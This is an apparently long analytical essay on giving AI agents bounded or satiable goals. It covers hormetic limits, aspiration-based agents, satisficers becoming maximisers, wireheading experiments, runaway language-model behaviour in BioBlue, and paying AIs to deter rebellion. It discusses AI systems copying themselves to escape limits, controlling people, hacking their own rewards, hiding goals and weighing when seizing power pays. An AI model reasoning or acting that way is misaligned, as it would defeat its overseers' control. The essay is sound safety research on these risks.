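*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how often an agent repeats an action, a method it calls hormetic alignment. The method relies on a psychological theory that a pleasant experience produces a quick good feeling, followed by a weaker but longer-lasting bad one. Someone who eats a sweet every few hours recovers in between, but if they eat sweets constantly, the bad feelings build up faster than they fade.

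The researchers model this with equations that pharmacologists use for drugs, treating each action as a dose. Plotting total benefit against frequency can give an inverted U. Its peak is the best frequency, and the "hormetic limit" is the higher frequency at which total benefit falls back to zero. They think it plausible that every behaviour, even generosity or laughter, has such a limit, which amounts to applying Bateson's rule to actions.

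The researchers imagined an AI system that makes paperclips for an office of ten people, which needs 0.015 paperclips a minute, or about one an hour. They adjusted one parameter, which controls the strength of the after-effect, until the curve peaked at that rate. The limit was then about 0.025 a minute, or 1.5 an hour. In a second version, the office needed a single batch of five. After another adjustment, the curve peaked at five paperclips and reached its limit at about 12.

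For other actions, the agent would consult a database of curves for similar behaviours and ask a person if it found none. It would then choose an action with a good combination of peak and limit.

The simulation shows that such a curve can represent a limit, but not that the method can discover one. The agent makes about one paperclip an hour because the researchers decided that the office needed one an hour. They also warn that some parameter settings produce a curve that stays positive at every frequency and therefore sets no limit. If the simulated period is too short, it captures little of the slow after-effects, so doing more always looks better.

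A limit on the rate of production also does not limit the total. At 1.5 paperclips an hour, an agent makes about 13,000 a year, and a thousand copies of it make 13 million without any copy exceeding its limit. The curve for making paperclips does not restrict other actions, such as building walls around the paperclips. Henry and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent rewarded for human pleasure might stimulate people's brains directly. They present their method as an additional safeguard rather than a guarantee.

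### Aiming for a range

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives agents "aspirations", meaning acceptable ranges for one or more quantities, instead of a quantity to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. The project does not depend on biology.

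With a single quantity, the agent works roughly as follows:

1. It calculates the highest and lowest average results that it could achieve from its current position.
2. It picks any action it likes, for example one that seems cautious.
3. If that action would put the average outside the acceptable range, it also picks an action that errs in the other direction. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the range.
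4. After acting, it works out a new range for the remaining steps and starts again.

Suppose an agent should make 100 paperclips on average, and has a small machine that makes 80 and a large one that makes 140. It can achieve this average by using the small machine with probability two thirds and the large one with probability one third.

Dima and colleagues prove that their method always meets a feasible aspiration if the agent has a correct model of its environment. But the guarantee covers only the average. The agent in the example averages 100 paperclips without ever making exactly 100, and a 1% chance of 10,000 paperclips with a 99% chance of none would also average 100. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest further criteria, such as keeping results close to the average, staying near some default behaviour, and avoiding situations in which a malfunctioning agent could cause chaos.

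A bounded goal leaves room for safety criteria because many plans can usually achieve a result within a range, whereas only a few maximise a quantity. The researchers advise against strictly minimising any safety measure, because that would bring back the risks of optimisation. They prefer some randomness, since an action picked at random is unlikely to be unusually harmful.

However, an agent with room to be cautious may still act dangerously. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many decision rules tend to favour power even if they do not maximise anything. In one simple example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. In general, if changing a rule's settings can redirect it to any of many outcomes, most settings lead to the larger group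 of outcomes. An agent that stays active can reach more outcomes than one that is shut down, so most settings favour staying active. Designers can deliberately choose one of the exceptions, but removing maximisation from the design is not enough to produce one.

Heitzig's later work again gives AI systems a quantity to increase. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems should "softly" maximise people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, with allowances for inequality and risk. They cautiously suggest that this may be safer than maximising utility directly.

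### An agent that is never quite sure

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 from having exactly 100 paperclips and 0 from having any other number, and is 99% sure that it has 100. Raising its confidence to 99.99% increases its expected utility by 0.0099. If it maximises expected utility, it will therefore keep checking as long as the gain from each check is greater than the utility it loses by checking. It might recount the paperclips, then install a camera, then fortify the room.

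Soares illustrates the problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. If a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one 0, extra water cannot raise the score above 1. But a broom with resources to spare will keep pouring even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. According to MIRI's transcript, the goal was bounded from the start, and the problem came from maximising its expected value.

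A penalty for effort can stop this process, but where it stops depends on the size of the penalty. The table shows whether an agent takes each step when the penalty for that step is 0.001 or 0.00001 in utility.

| Confidence | Gain in expected utility | Cost of 0.001 | Cost of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.009 | Yes | Yes |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.0009 | No | Yes |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | 0.00009 | No | Yes |
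| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 0.000009 | No | No |

Each time the effort required falls tenfold, the agent cuts its remaining chance of failure tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%. A more capable agent can usually do the same work with less effort, so effort becomes a weaker limit on extreme behaviour as agents improve.

The bound still prevents some extreme behaviour. Once the agent is 99% sure of success, it can raise that chance by at most one percentage point, and it will reject any plan that lowers it. It would not try to seize a factory if the attempt carried a 10% risk of losing the paperclips. By contrast, an agent that values every paperclip equally would give up its 100 for a 1% chance of a million, because that gamble yields an average of 10,000 paperclips. A bound therefore deters extreme plans that are risky, but not those that are safe and take little effort, and a very capable agent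 may find more plans that are both.

An aspiration-based agent can avoid the pressure towards certainty. Dima and colleagues note that its goal can be a minimum probability of success, such as 95%. An agent that is already 99% sure of success has met that goal and gains nothing from further precautions, though it could still take them. An upper limit of 97% would forbid them, but an agent that found the task easy would then sometimes have to fail on purpose.

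### Controlling whatever disturbs the target

An agent with a squared penalty has another reason to keep working after it reaches its target. Its expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = (average − target)² + variance

Suppose the agent keeps an office at its target of 21°C on average, but people opening doors and windows make the temperature vary with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The first part of the loss is zero because the average is on target, but the variance is 3², so the expected loss is 9. If the agent locks the windows and restricts who comes in, the standard deviation might fall to 1 degree and the expected loss to 1. An agent whose average is already on target can therefore reduce its expected loss by 8 by controlling the people it serves.

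Pihlakas's agent can therefore stay idle only while nothing threatens to disturb its targets. The squared penalty also gives rare disasters a large weight, because the loss has no upper limit. A 1% chance of being 100 units off target adds 100 to the expected loss, as much as being 10 units off all the time. If the designers capped the loss at 25, the same risk would add only 0.25.

A wider target removes most of the incentive to control small disturbances. Suppose there is no penalty between 15 and 27°C, and outside that range the penalty is the squared distance from the nearer end. If the temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the expected penalty is now about 0.1, so locking the windows can improve the score very little. This protection comes from tolerating variation, not from the bound, since the best possible score is zero with either target.

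### A mild agent that builds an unrestrained one

If a penalty on effort keeps an agent from fortifying the room, the agent may be able to get the same result by building another agent without that penalty. A commenter on Pihlakas's essay describes an AI system that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It is too lazy to build a fortress around the bin, but it can rent a server, copy its own code, delete the part that makes it lazy and let the copy do the work.

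With invented numbers, suppose that the fortress would raise the agent's confidence from 99% to 99.99%.

| Option | Gain | Cost counted by the agent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the fortress itself | 0.0099 | 0.02 | −0.0101 |
| Have a copy build it | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.0089 |
| Have a copy build it, counting the copy's effort | 0.0099 | 0.021 | −0.0111 |

The agent has the copy build the fortress unless the agent's goal also counts the copy's effort. The commenter adds that other goals do not help, because the agent can pursue those while the copy builds.

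Pihlakas replies that this could happen, and that he considers homeostasis necessary but not sufficient for safety. He argues that making the copy would have a downside, since the original agent would be responsible for the copy's actions. He also says that a powerful agent should never have just one goal, and that a properly built copy would respect all the original's goals and stop adding to the walls once other tasks mattered more. He adds that people probably want the paperclips in order to take them away, so the number does not need to stay at 100 forever.

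The last point is the strongest, because a task that ends when someone collects the paperclips gives the agent no reason to guard them afterwards. The others mostly describe what a well-designed agent would do. An agent treats the copy's side effects as a drawback only if its designers have found a way to make it do so, and the objection is that this is difficult.

Stuart Armstrong made an earlier version of the objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer, in his definition, is an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. Armstrong argues that turning itself into a maximiser may be an easy way for it to reach that level. A commenter on the post gives the example of a game show:

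- A player who loses a coin toss gets 8 paperclips.
- A player who wins can take 9 paperclips, or refuse them and get 10.

Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, would accept 9 if she won the toss and get 8 if she lost. Her expected result before the toss is therefore 8.5, which is below her target. She can meet the target only by turning herself into a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for 10 if she won, raising her expected result to exactly 9.

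The result changes if the limit applies to the number of paperclips instead of the expected number. If any paperclips beyond 9 are worth nothing to Sally, both strategies are worth 8.5 and she has no reason to change. A satisficer that wants an expected 9 paperclips would also, strangely, be satisfied with a 1% chance of 1,000, because that averages 10. If only the first 9 count, the gamble is worth just 0.09. Armstrong replied that an agent with this kind of limit is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He is right, so the problem of certainty applies to it.

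Yudkowsky and Soares make the objection more generally in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can we just make it lazy?* compares a lazy AI system to a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant, and concludes that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training an AI system to avoid excessive effort would produce only a superficial habit that would not last as the system became more capable. Companies would also have little commercial reason to try.

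They describe the lazy person as a simplification. Their deeper reason is that a structure for planning is simpler and more stable if it pushes the world in one direction than if it pushes a little and then stops. They base this prediction about what training produces on their reading of past research. The fortress calculation shows that a mild agent can have a reason to build an unrestrained one, but not that every mild agent will.

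### One insatiable preference among many

Pihlakas relies on having several goals to keep an agent moderate, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more goals make moderation less likely. *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page of their supplement, starts with a person who wants enough oxygen and also wants to improve the world. These desires cannot be satisfied together, even though the desire for oxygen can be satisfied by itself. If an AI system has many goals and only one of them is insatiable, it will want to use all remaining resources for that one. The more complicated its goals are, the more likely that at least one cannot be fully satisfied.

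The argument assumes that the agent adds its preferences together, or combines them in some other way that lets a gain in one goal always raise the total. The table shows two versions of an agent that wants up to 10 units of oxygen and an unlimited number of stamps. The first version's utility is the amount of oxygen, capped at 10 units, plus a thousandth of the number of stamps. The second version's utility is either the capped amount of oxygen or the number of stamps, whichever is smaller.

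| Oxygen | Stamps | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.01 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

When the agent adds its preferences together, it never has enough stamps, even though each one is worth very little. One satiable preference makes the whole set satiable if the agent uses the minimum instead. A comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggests combining several goals by their minimum. But the minimum has the weakness that Pihlakas described. If the agent can never get more than 5 units of oxygen, improving anything else is worthless once it has 5 stamps, and it will spend everything trying to get more oxygen.

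The argument also assumes that pursuing the insatiable goal does little harm to the other goals. Other goals can restrain an insatiable one, but only while they conflict with it. Suppose an agent values s stamps at ln(1 + s), which has no upper limit, but each stamp it collects disturbs people by 0.01 units, and it subtracts the square of the total disturbance. It stops at about 70 stamps, where the next stamp would add about as much loss as value. If it finds a way to halve the disturbance per stamp, it stops at about 141. If it can avoid disturbing anyone, or avoid having the disturbance measured, it never stops.

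Yudkowsky and Soares expect little conflict of this kind. They compare AI systems to people who destroy chimpanzees' habitat because they want land and wood, not because they hate chimpanzees. These people can take more land without giving up the land they already have. An AI system might lose very little by leaving humans alone, but it would still need some reason to accept that loss. A system with a strong goal of leaving people's surroundings unchanged would have one, so the comparison is most relevant to a system that doesn't care about people at all.

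They add that a goal can be insatiable without being a desire for more of something. An AI system whose only goal is for a particular car to be red could keep using resources to check the car's colour and defend it against anyone who might paint it blue. A goal that can be satisfied may still require a lot of resources. A system that needed the resources of one solar system would probably start by using the Earth's.

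### What the bound does by itself

A bound on utility removes the reward for ever larger amounts, which also removes the reason to risk a good result for an enormous one. Any other protection depends on how the designers limit the system's effort, scope and side effects.

| Extreme action | Does the bound stop it? | What else could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risking 100 paperclips for a 1% chance of a million | Yes | – |
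| Building a fortress to become more certain | No | Effort costs, or a minimum probability as the goal |
| Having a copy build the fortress | No | Counting the copy's effort |
| Locking an office to keep its temperature steady | No | A wide acceptable range, or a goal of letting people come and go |
| Guarding the paperclips forever | No | A task that ends when someone collects them |
| Using all remaining resources for one insatiable goal | No, if other goals are bounded but this one is not | Other goals that conflict with it |

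Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, defines a task as a goal that is bounded in space, time, the extent to which an agent can fulfil it, and the effort required. A bounded utility function limits only the extent of fulfilment. He would also apply the limits to the system's internal processes, because a program with a modest overall goal may contain a part that tries to get as much computer memory as it can.

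Limits on time and space are useful even when extreme actions are easy for the agent. If an agent's task is to have 100 paperclips ready by five o'clock, it gains nothing from a wall that it would finish at six, however easy the wall is to build. It could still go to extremes before five to make sure the paperclips are ready, so a deadline has to be combined with a goal that tolerates some chance of failure.

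## What happens when AI systems are given bounded goals?

An AI system has to acquire a bounded goal through training or read it in an instruction, and either step can go wrong. Most arguments about bounded goals skip these steps because they are about an agent that already has the goal and pursues it perfectly. Researchers have tested both training and instructions, mainly with small neural networks in simple games and with language models in short text simulations.

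### Three needs and a ceiling of 0.75

Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* tests whether a standard algorithm can learn a task when part of its reward is bounded. The agents played two maze-like games, DoorKey and KeyCorridor, in which an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door. The agent must then reach a goal square in DoorKey, which allows 640 steps in total, or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor, which allows 270. Solving either game earns up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions.

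Metoyer added a second reward based on three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and stays between 0 and 1. In DoorKey, a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking up an object reduces the need to grasp to zero, and opening or closing a door reduces the need to open to zero. The agent's drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the second reward at each step is the decrease in drive.

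The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Drive-reduction rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can get at most 0.75 in total reward from its needs in an episode. Discounting later rewards does not raise this maximum.

In some runs, Metoyer turned an action that normally does nothing into a button that resets all three needs to zero. The agent could then "wirehead", or tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The first press earns a reward of 0.75 at once. Later presses only recover the reward the agent lost as its needs grew again.

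The best strategy is to press the button once or twice and also solve the game. An agent that presses once and reaches the DoorKey goal on step 18 earns 0.75 from the button and about 0.97 for the task. It loses at most 0.03 as its needs grow back by 1/160 per step, so its total is about 1.7. An agent that fails the task cannot get more than 0.75. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each game and found a solution worth more than 0.75 in every one.

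### Satisfied agents that did not solve the task

The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Each run lasted two million steps, and the table shows how many runs solved the game. "Normalisation" is an optional setting that rescales the learning signals in each batch so that their spread is similar from one batch to the next.

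| Game | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| **DoorKey, total** | | | **2 of 80** | **71 of 80** |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

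The needs helped until the agents could satisfy them directly. In DoorKey with normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to 20, but adding the button as well reduced it to 1.

The agents pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, rather than constantly. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press it on 14%. The agents' overall behaviour stayed close to random. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and they usually wandered until time was nearly up.

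When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, their average drive was below 0.05 and they collected 93 to 96% of the ceiling. Their total reward was about 0.7, less than half of the 1.46 or more available on every layout. The reward was therefore specified well enough for an ideal agent to solve the task, but the learning algorithm did not find that solution.

### Why the learning may have failed

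Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent would press the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which would probably keep its needs low and earn most of the 0.75 before learning anything. Reaching the goal is much rarer. If an agent does so in 2% of episodes, the task adds at most 0.02 points to its average reward, and the algorithm has few successes to learn from. Normalisation may make this worse, because the frequent button rewards then set the scale for the rare success.

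The training logs fit this account. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with a button, 79 reached the goal at least once, and half of the 80 did so within about 27,000 steps. But 77 runs later failed, and only 7 of those had partly learned the task before losing it. Most agents had reached the goal by chance without learning how to return to it.

Penalising each press solved the problem, as long as the penalty was large enough. These runs used DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalisation turned on.

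| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Median presses per episode | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 27 presses subtract 0.27 points, which is less than the agent can gain from its needs. With a penalty of 0.1, the same presses would subtract 2.7 points, so an agent that kept pressing at that rate would lose more than it could gain. But designers can only penalize an exploit that they know about and can detect.

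### What the ceiling did prevent

Some agents without a button wasted time another way, which Metoyer calls farming. They kept dropping and picking up the key, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. Farming was more common when needs grew faster. In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents farmed in no runs at a growth rate of 1/160, in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming didn't benefit the agents overall, because their other two needs kept growing while they did it. At the fastest rate, 1/20, the agents that farmed ended up with a negative reward from their needs.

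A comparison with an unbounded reward gives some support for a ceiling. With normalisation off, none of the needs-based DoorKey runs farmed rewards. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door movement, with no ceiling, all 20 runs farmed it, making about 297 pick-ups per episode. A bound can therefore remove the reward for endless repetition, although it didn't keep the agents with a button on task.

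### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results supported 14 and did not support 9, including these five:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A cost of 0.1 per press is too low to restore the task | 3 of 20 runs solve it | 20 of 20 |
| Agents also farm in KeyCorridor when needs grow fast | 12 of 20 farm | 0 of 20 |
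| Starting agents near the goal early in training prevents farming | 0 to 4 of 20 farm | 10 of 20 |
| Agents with a button partly learn the task, then lose it | At least 20% | 9% |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Faster than with needs that do not grow | 311,832 steps to a first solution, against 283,424 |

A formula for predicting how strongly a reward would encourage agents to farm also failed. These failures show that the theory of the reward poorly predicted what PPO would learn, even in a game with seven actions.

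All the runs used one algorithm with almost the same settings. One setting rewards an agent for varying its actions. Metoyer did not try changing it, though doing so might matter a great deal, since the failed agents acted nearly at random. The experiments took only about 16 hours on one Apple computer, so other researchers could easily test this.

### Language models with targets

A language model can be given a bounded goal in plain words, without any training on the task. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model had 10 trials per task, and each trial lasted 100 turns. On every turn, the model received a record of its previous actions and rewards and replied with one or two numbers, such as how much food to eat.

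| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One homeostatic variable | Eat enough to stay near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two homeostatic variables | Do the same for two independent variables | Both often drove one variable far above its target |
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without depleting the stock | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
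| Two goals with diminishing returns | Split up to 10 units a turn between the goals | Both often put everything into one goal |

In one trial with two homeostatic variables, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets of 100 for about 40 turns. It then began adding to the second variable regardless of whether it was below its target, and that variable ended 227 units too high. In another trial, the model added 20 units to the second variable, then 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions until it was adding more than 300 at a time. The second variable ended 10,978 units above its target, although the model was still regulating the first, which ended only 3 units off.

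One of Claude 3.5 Haiku's trials shows how much this kind of failure can lower the score. The two goals started with totals of 110 and 120. The model put all 10 units into the first goal on each of the 90 turns from turn 11 onwards, so the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The reward for each goal grew with the logarithm of its total, and the model earned about 254 points, while an even split would have earned about 337. The model also lost more than 21,000 points over those 90 turns to a per-turn penalty for imbalance.

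The resource task produced milder failures. With a full stock of 20 units, a model could harvest 5 units every turn and the stock would fully regrow. In one trial, GPT-4o mini instead cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, even after the stock had reached its maximum. Such needless caution also fails to follow the goal, but it is less worrying than taking too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their raw logs but no failure rates or average scores. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the project by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages hide the failures because the failures begin on different turns and affect different variables. This is a good reason not to rely on an averaged graph, but the team could still have counted the trials that ended far from the target. Without such a count, the examples show that these failures happen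 but not how often.

The post also reports that models usually do not recover after they begin to fail. Recovery is slow in the homeostatic tasks because a model can add to a variable but cannot subtract from it. Random changes lower each variable by about 1 unit per turn on average, so a model whose variable was 227 units too high would need to eat nothing for more than 200 turns to return to the acceptable range. In the worst trials, the model kept eating even though it could have stopped.

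### Maximising or copying?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the behaviour of a runaway optimiser. One of their hypotheses is that training has left language models with a tendency to maximise. Another is that a model repeats patterns from its own earlier replies, which remain in its context. They did not test either hypothesis.

The numbers in the worst trial fit copying better than maximising. The instructions said that food was unlimited, so a model trying to eat as much as possible could have asked for a million units at once. Instead, the model added 5 each time, as if continuing a sequence. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract also favours this explanation, but leaves open why the problem appears only when there are several objectives. More recently, Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that long, open-ended discussions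 between models can settle into stable behaviours that do not depend on the topic.

The case for bounded goals depends partly on why models fail. If they tend to maximise, training them on rewards with diminishing returns might help, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest. If they are repeating their own earlier actions, a shorter history or a regular reminder of the target might help more. Either kind of failure could do damage in a system that controls something important.

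The rewards may also have contributed. Models earned 1 point for every unit they ate, with no upper limit, and lost 10 points per unit of deviation once a variable was more than 10 units from its target. The instructions were to "optimise for the best rewards". The penalty should have deterred overeating, since a model that ate 325 units in one turn earned 325 points and lost more than 100,000. But the task combined a bounded goal with an unbounded reward for eating, and a version without that reward would be a cleaner test.

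### Stating the limit more clearly

In the task with diminishing returns, the models did better when the instructions said balance was beneficial, though some trials still failed. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) found a stronger effect when models requested shares of a common resource. When GPT-4.1 Mini was told to maximise total welfare and had no cap on its requests, it claimed much more than it needed, with an average overclaim ratio of 0.64. A visible cap reduced the ratio to 0.07, and adding a rule to request only what was needed reduced it to zero.

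Agents can also treat a limit as a target, so telling them the maximum is different from telling them how much is enough. Among 256 decisions in which an agent needed less than 30 units, agents asked for exactly the cap 16 times when they could see it and twice when it was hidden. They never did so when given the rule about need.

These comparisons were not planned in advance, and the episodes were very short, averaging about two model calls each (10,720 calls over 5,280 episodes in the full experiment). The experiment therefore could not have detected a failure like GPT-4o mini's, which began after 40 turns of good behaviour.

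### Good enough on all rewards but one

Another approach applies the limit as the model writes, rather than relying on the model to follow it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which adjusts a language model's choice of words to maximise one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The invented scores below show how this differs from adding the rewards together.

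| Possible answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Meets a threshold of −12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −20 | −11 | No |
| B | 7 | −10 | −3 | Yes |
| C | 4 | −2 | 2 | Yes |

A system that maximises the sum picks C, while one that uses the threshold picks B, the most helpful of the acceptable answers. SITAlign applies the idea to one token, or piece of a word, at a time:

1. It takes ten likely next tokens.
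2. It estimates how the finished answer would score on each reward if it continued with each token.
3. It works out how much weight each secondary reward needs to reach its threshold. A reward that is already comfortably above its threshold gets a weight of zero.
4. It favours tokens with high weighted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from what the original model would write.

The researchers sorted answers by their harmlessness scores, on a scale from −36 to 0, and chose −12 as the threshold. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers concluded there was little need to raise scores above −12.

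GPT-4 judged how often answers from SITAlign, and from a rival method that maximises a weighted sum of rewards, were at least as good as those of a baseline. On helpfulness, this rate was 22.3% higher for SITAlign when harmlessness had a threshold, and about 10% higher when humour did. The rival did better on the rewards with thresholds, as one would expect, because it kept optimising them.

These gains show that a threshold can leave more room for the main goal, but they are weaker evidence of safety. GPT-4 still rated up to a tenth of the answers that scored above −12 as harmful, and the formal guarantee applies to the expected score, so individual answers can fall below the threshold. The main reward also has no ceiling. Reward models are imperfect, and a system that strongly optimizes for one may find bad answers that score well. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds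 reduce this problem. The experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### How far small environments carry

Pihlakas has built grid worlds that combine several kinds of goal. In one, an agent must keep its food and water within a healthy range while collecting gold, which has no limit. This resembles having one insatiable preference among many satiable ones. He argues that designers should treat safety goals somewhat like constraints, which an agent may trade off a little but not indefinitely. Agents train on one set of random layouts and are tested on new ones, so they cannot succeed by memorising a map. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that early comparisons in these grid worlds may point to weaknesses that language models share with ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

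An agent's internal design may matter as much as the shape of its reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), agents searched a grid for several resources, each with its own target level. Staying beside one resource satisfied one need while the others ran down. Agents with a separate module for each need did better than agents with a single system for all of them.

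DoorKey is a simple game, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a bounded reward is enough to keep a learning system on its task. We can't infer from it how often a large model would fail in the same way. Metoyer speculates that a similar problem could arise if developers trained a language model on a frequent reward that it could give itself and a rare reward for real success. Nobody has tested this with Metoyer's design.

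Results from older language models apply even less reliably to current ones. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the BioBlue tasks on the leading models of 2026, which often complete software projects that need far more than 100 steps. In a related setting, where several models share a renewable resource, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* reproduced an earlier study's claims that the outcome depends on model size. GPT-4o mini's failures may therefore not occur in larger models, or may begin later.

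Success in these environments would not be strong evidence of safety either. An agent in DoorKey cannot copy itself, acquire more computers or restrict what people do, so the environment cannot test whether a bounded goal would prevent those actions. A more informative experiment would give a current model a target it could easily meet, thousands of steps, and tempting but unnecessary ways to gain resources or control. Researchers could then count how often the model used them after reaching the target.

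## Would satiable AI systems be easier to cooperate with?

If an AI system ends up with satiable goals that its developers never intended, they may still be able to get it to cooperate by offering it something it wants in return. An agent that reliably gets most of what it wants has little to gain from seizing power, and it would lose what it already receives if the attempt failed. Two proposals from 2026 rely on this idea. One is to train AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have, and the other is to give them the harmless things they already want.

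Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, describes an AI system that secretly wants to make paperclips. If it pursued this goal openly, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so rebellion is its only hope of making many. Paying it for its work and letting it spend the money on paperclips would give it something to lose by rebelling.

### Half of everything, or $394

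How much developers must offer an agent to keep it from rebelling depends on the shape of its utility function. Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it everything and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If its utility is linear in resources, rebelling is worth as much to it as owning half of everything, so the developers would have to offer more than half. The agent might not believe such an offer, and if it did receive half of everything, it might soon be able to take the rest.

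Now suppose the agent has the bounded utility function from the first section, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w). It thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will keep their promise to pay x dollars, and that otherwise it will get nothing. Its utility cannot exceed 1, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. It will cooperate if:

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Dividing both sides by 0.51 gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must be greater than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. A promise of $394 is enough, even though the agent only half believes it and the alternative is a 50% chance of unlimited wealth.

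If p is the agent's estimate of the chance of payment, q its estimate of the chance of a successful rebellion and α the constant in its utility function (0.01 here), the general condition is:

x > (1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

The table compares this agent with one whose utility is linear.

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment to the bounded agent | Share of everything for the linear agent |
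|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $70 | Over 50% |
| 90% | 10% | $12 | Over 11% |
| 90% | 50% | $82 | Over 56% |
| 51% | 50% | $394 | Over 98% |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | Over 98% |
| 50% | 51% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

The $394 is the present value of all future payments, or about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts the future by 10% a year. Forethought recommends paying each running copy of the system, in case the copies do not care about one another's income, and paying much more than the minimum, in case the developers have misjudged the agent.

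Developers who want to pay an AI to give up a chance at vast resources need its utility function to have a ceiling, because diminishing returns alone are not enough. Suppose an agent with utility ln(1 + w) trusts the developers completely. To give up a 50% chance of W dollars, it needs a payment of about √W. That is $32 million if W is a quadrillion dollars, and $32 billion if W is a million times larger. The resources of the universe are far larger still, so the payment would be too.

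They have more freedom over how quickly the function approaches that ceiling. If α is 0.000001, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks developers could afford for a system doing superintelligent work. At small stakes this agent seems almost indifferent to risk. It values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000, so an experimenter who offered it only small gambles could easily miss its caution about large ones.

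Forethought chose this family of functions, known as constant absolute risk aversion, partly because the agent does not take more risks as it gets richer. Its existing wealth scales all the differences in utility between its options by the same factor, so the agent makes the same choices with $1 or $1 million in the bank.

### When a payment is not enough

No payment will deter the agent from rebelling if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. In an online discussion of Forethought's proposal, Thornley notes that a salary with a present value of $800 gives the example agent 99.97% of its maximum utility. If the agent were sure of that salary, it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. If it thought there was a 90% chance of payment, that threshold would fall to just under 90%, and doubling the salary would barely raise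 it.

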